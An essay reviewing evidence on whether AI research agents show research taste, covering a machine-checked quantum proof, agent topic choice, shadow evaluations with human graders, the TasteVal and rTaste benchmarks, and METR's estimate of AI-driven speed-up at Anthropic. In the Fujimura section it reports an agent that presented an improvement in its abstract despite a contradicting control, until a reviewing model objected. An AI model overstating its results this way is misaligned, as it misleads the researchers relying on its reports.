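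The other four hypotheses may be better evidence of novelty, because no one had already answered them in unpublished work. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of these hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories. If one of these leads to a confirmed finding, it will be a clearer case of discovery than the widely publicized hypothesis.

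All three cases came from collaborations with Google. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that Google's 2025 account was more of a showcase than a technical description, and that other scientists could not easily repeat the work without Google. In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a version of the system for individual researchers. Independent users could now count how many of the system's ideas fail, which is missing from the three cases.

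### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematics avoids most of these disputes. In 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the system ran on a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run.

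Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed the conjecture in 2009. It concerns how many times a computer has to read its input. For some specially structured problems, a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. The conjecture implies that for yes-or-no questions, no such advantage exists on most random inputs.

The exact statement is about polynomials. Take a polynomial $p$ of degree $d$ in any number of variables, each equal to −1 or 1, and suppose that its value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the average squared change in $p$ when that variable flips. The conjecture says that at least one variable has influence

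$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(p)\ \ge\ \left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{d}\right)^{C},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of $p$ over random inputs and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the number of variables.

If a quantum algorithm reads its input $T$ times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$. An ordinary computer can repeatedly read the most influential variable and substitute its value into the polynomial. An influential variable always exists until the polynomial is nearly constant, so the ordinary computer can estimate the quantum algorithm's answer on most inputs after a number of reads that grows only polynomially with $T$.

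A computer has checked every step of the proof in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. Aaronson (2026) adds in the blog post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. A skeptic only needs to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture, which is a far smaller job than checking the proof and doesn't require trusting a reviewer's taste or a company's choice of cell line. There is also little doubt that the result is new, since specialists had known the problem for 17 years without solving it.

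Selection also matters less here than it did for the workshop papers, because Lean rejects a wrong proof however many times a system tries. One proof therefore shows that the system can do new and valuable research, but not how often it would succeed on other problems.

This was a verifiable task posed by people, much like a benchmark item, but nobody knew the solution beforehand, so it could not have leaked into the training data. The system did not have to find a problem worth solving, which is a separate part of research taste.

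## Do these systems show research taste that benchmarks miss?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. A researcher can have one of these abilities without the others. Some run careful experiments on uninteresting problems, and others pick interesting problems but mistake noise for a discovery.

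An end-to-end system would seem to need all three, but people supplied much of the taste in the best-known demonstrations. They picked which of the AI Scientist's ideas to pursue and set the co-scientist's goals. FARS had more freedom, and reviewers criticized its experiments more than anything else.

### Letting the agent choose the question

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, separates three choices: the research area, the specific question, and which results to report. Fujimura set the area in a sentence or two, let an ordinary coding agent choose the question, and reported every run.

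During 13 development runs, changes to those one or two sentences coincided with large shifts in topic. With no field set, the agent listed two ideas, picked a classical probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes of its three hours. With the field set to computer science, it mostly chose topics such as caches, document retrieval and tools for coding agents. In one of these runs, seven of its 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or deduplication. The instructions limited the agent's own resources in similar ways, so it seems to have taken its topics from its working conditions.

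For the next run, Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems that could be studied with open data. This time, 14 of the same model's 15 candidates were about societal problems, and it chose to study the monitoring of drinking water for PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants.

These runs were not controlled comparisons, because Fujimura changed other instructions at the same time. Human researchers also follow their supervisors and funders when choosing topics. Still, an agent that switches from studying caches to studying drinking water after an edit to its instructions has shown little judgment of its own about what is worth studying.

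The agents also converged on similar topics within a fixed area. In the five runs that Fujimura used to evaluate the final system, four of the chosen studies used the same kind of data, numerical summaries of satellite images, though no run could see another. This was partly because the procedure required a recent technology with public data to check the answers against. AI reviewers from two other companies gave the papers low marks for generality and clarity and middling to low marks for novelty. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. Fujimura concludes that the system is still weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters and is not fixed in advance.

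In one draft, the agent clearly misinterpreted its results. It had planned a control with shuffled satellite data, and the shuffled data produced changes as large as the real data did, but the agent still presented the improvement in the abstract. It withdrew the claim after a second model reviewed the draft.

### Shadow evaluations

Fujimura's papers had only AI reviewers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used human graders in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, so it can't look up the answer. That paper's authors grade the result, and they know where the difficulties lie because they have already spent months on the same question.

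They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for GPUs (the chips that run the experiments) and full web access. It could also send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

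The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. This was better than most of the study's coauthors had expected. Before seeing any results, nine of the 11 who answered the question had predicted that the agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

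The papers were poor, however. The graders gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs:

1. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs, and drew broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.
2. They responded to criticism without new ideas. When AI reviewers rejected a draft, they narrowed its claims and added caveats.
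3. They reran individual experiments but never abandoned a failing approach and started again.
4. They managed their resources badly, leaving more than half of their model credits unspent.
5. They lost track of instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

The last two are project management problems that better software around the model might fix. The first three are failures of taste, and they appeared after a good start. Both sets of authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agent working on tables then rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It later argued that no detector using the model's internal workings could succeed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a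 few failed tests.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to check whether the original model or its software had caused the failures. Nearly all the failures recurred, although this agent found a real-world dataset. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. The set-up also required a paper, so an agent could not stop if it had no good result.

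The lack of a human comparison seems to me at least as important as these biases. The original research took months, and nobody knows what a good researcher new to the question would produce in six days. But the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning. More time alone would not have fixed those problems, because the agents had time left and didn't use it well.

Newer models have since replaced both of the models tested. Kirgis and colleagues planned a follow-up on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The August result is good evidence that strong engineering did not come with research judgment in the two tested models, but we can't infer from it how large the gap is now.

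### TasteVal

TasteVal is a benchmark that tries to measure taste separately from coding. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments and interprets their results but never writes the code. A fixed Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, carries out every experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret, but they describe an example they did not use. It asks the Researcher to select 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text as well as possible.

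Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and gave them the same Coder and the same limit of 40 hours on one GPU. The best expert attempt at each task became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the computing that the expert needed to reach a score, divided by what the model needed to reach it:

$$M=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}.$$

Here $s$ is the final score of the lower-scoring run, which counts as having used all 40 hours. If the model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes with a score the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

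Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.30 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. A run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results has not accelerated in the same way. Measured as progress from a naive solution to the expert's score, it has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, probably because improvement slows as a run goes on. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40, while a model scores 1.00 after 20 hours and 1.05 after 40. The model reaches the expert's final score in half the time, so its compute multiplier is 2, but its own final score is only 5% higher. Near the expert's level, a small gain in quality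 can therefore correspond to a large gain in efficiency. Efficiency matters a great deal to a laboratory that is short of compute, but it doesn't show that a model can find things experts would miss.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model label 540 of the submissions that the models had chosen as final. None contained a structural component that was absent from the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The task may have left little room for invention, since it set the problem and limited work to forty GPU hours.

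Claude Fable 5.1 was more clearly weak at interpreting results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Opus 4.8, the model that failed both shadow evaluations, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal (interval 0.45 to 1.78). It was therefore roughly as efficient as the best expert when it had a fixed problem and a score after each submission, but it made little progress on an open question. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this difference by hiding the scoring rule on four tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts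 the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the scores while they worked.

Even in these harder versions, someone else had chosen the problem. This matters for forecasts that use the result. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling rate into the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to choose experiments, but TasteVal has no data on whether it does.

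### rTaste

*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) gives agents more choice. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, working once as a single researcher and once as a team. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each result would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, so the study could examine ideas that are usually rejected without a test.

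The models used as judges rated 194 of 415 experiments (47%) as sound, valuable and new. They rated only 73 of those as also going beyond the source paper in a way few researchers would. Most of the rest checked the paper's claims or took an obvious next step. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same experiment.

The agents' rankings were less impressive than their proposals. An agent's first choice was the experiment that the judges valued most in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the agent had written first worked about as well. The agent's ranking was better by 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. An agent might write its best idea first, so this result doesn't prove that the agents had no taste. But the experiments they wrote first were also the most obvious ones, and 61% of them appeared on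 lists of follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone.

All the judges were models, and two of the three that rated the experiments' value were also among the models tested. They had the results when they rated the experiments, and they tended to favor obvious ones. They could therefore have underrated an unusual idea with an inconclusive result. The agents' rankings also had no consequences, because every experiment would run, and the agents had this information. Kanke did not have human researchers rank their own ideas for comparison, and humans might not have done much better.

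TasteVal finds that a model beats experts at choosing experiments, while rTaste finds little evidence that models can rank their own. Feedback may explain the difference. A TasteVal agent can start with a mediocre experiment, see its score and choose a better one next. An rTaste agent has to judge its ideas before seeing any results, and no single number defines success. A model could be very good at learning from feedback and still be poor at deciding in advance which question deserves the effort. The shadow evaluations fit this explanation, because the agents had plenty of results but no score to guide their choice of direction.

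### Evidence from inside AI laboratories

AI companies can observe whether their own researchers trust models to decide what to research and how to spend the budget. Kanke cites a METR report on four leading laboratories, covering February and March 2026, which found no evidence that any of them let agents make these decisions.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*; Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might be too generous. Leading a project is also different from deciding that the company should pursue it, so people could still be setting the agenda.

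Another of the company's measurements, which is closer to taste, compared the next steps that a model and a person each chose in a research session. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. It also reports that people were still better at judging which problems matter and recognizing dead-end approaches. Fujimura and Kirgis and colleagues observed similar weaknesses.

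Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the effect requires evidence from inside the companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

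A paper or benchmark score shows what a system can produce. METR's estimate is about whether using AI makes a real research organization faster, after people have spent time directing the systems and correcting their mistakes. Writing good papers is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have that effect.

The estimate is much weaker evidence about taste, because faster coding and more experiments could double the pace even if people still made every important choice. METR also measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark performance, so the result has some of the same limits as benchmarks. The result is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate under different methods of analysis, and 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

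Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.
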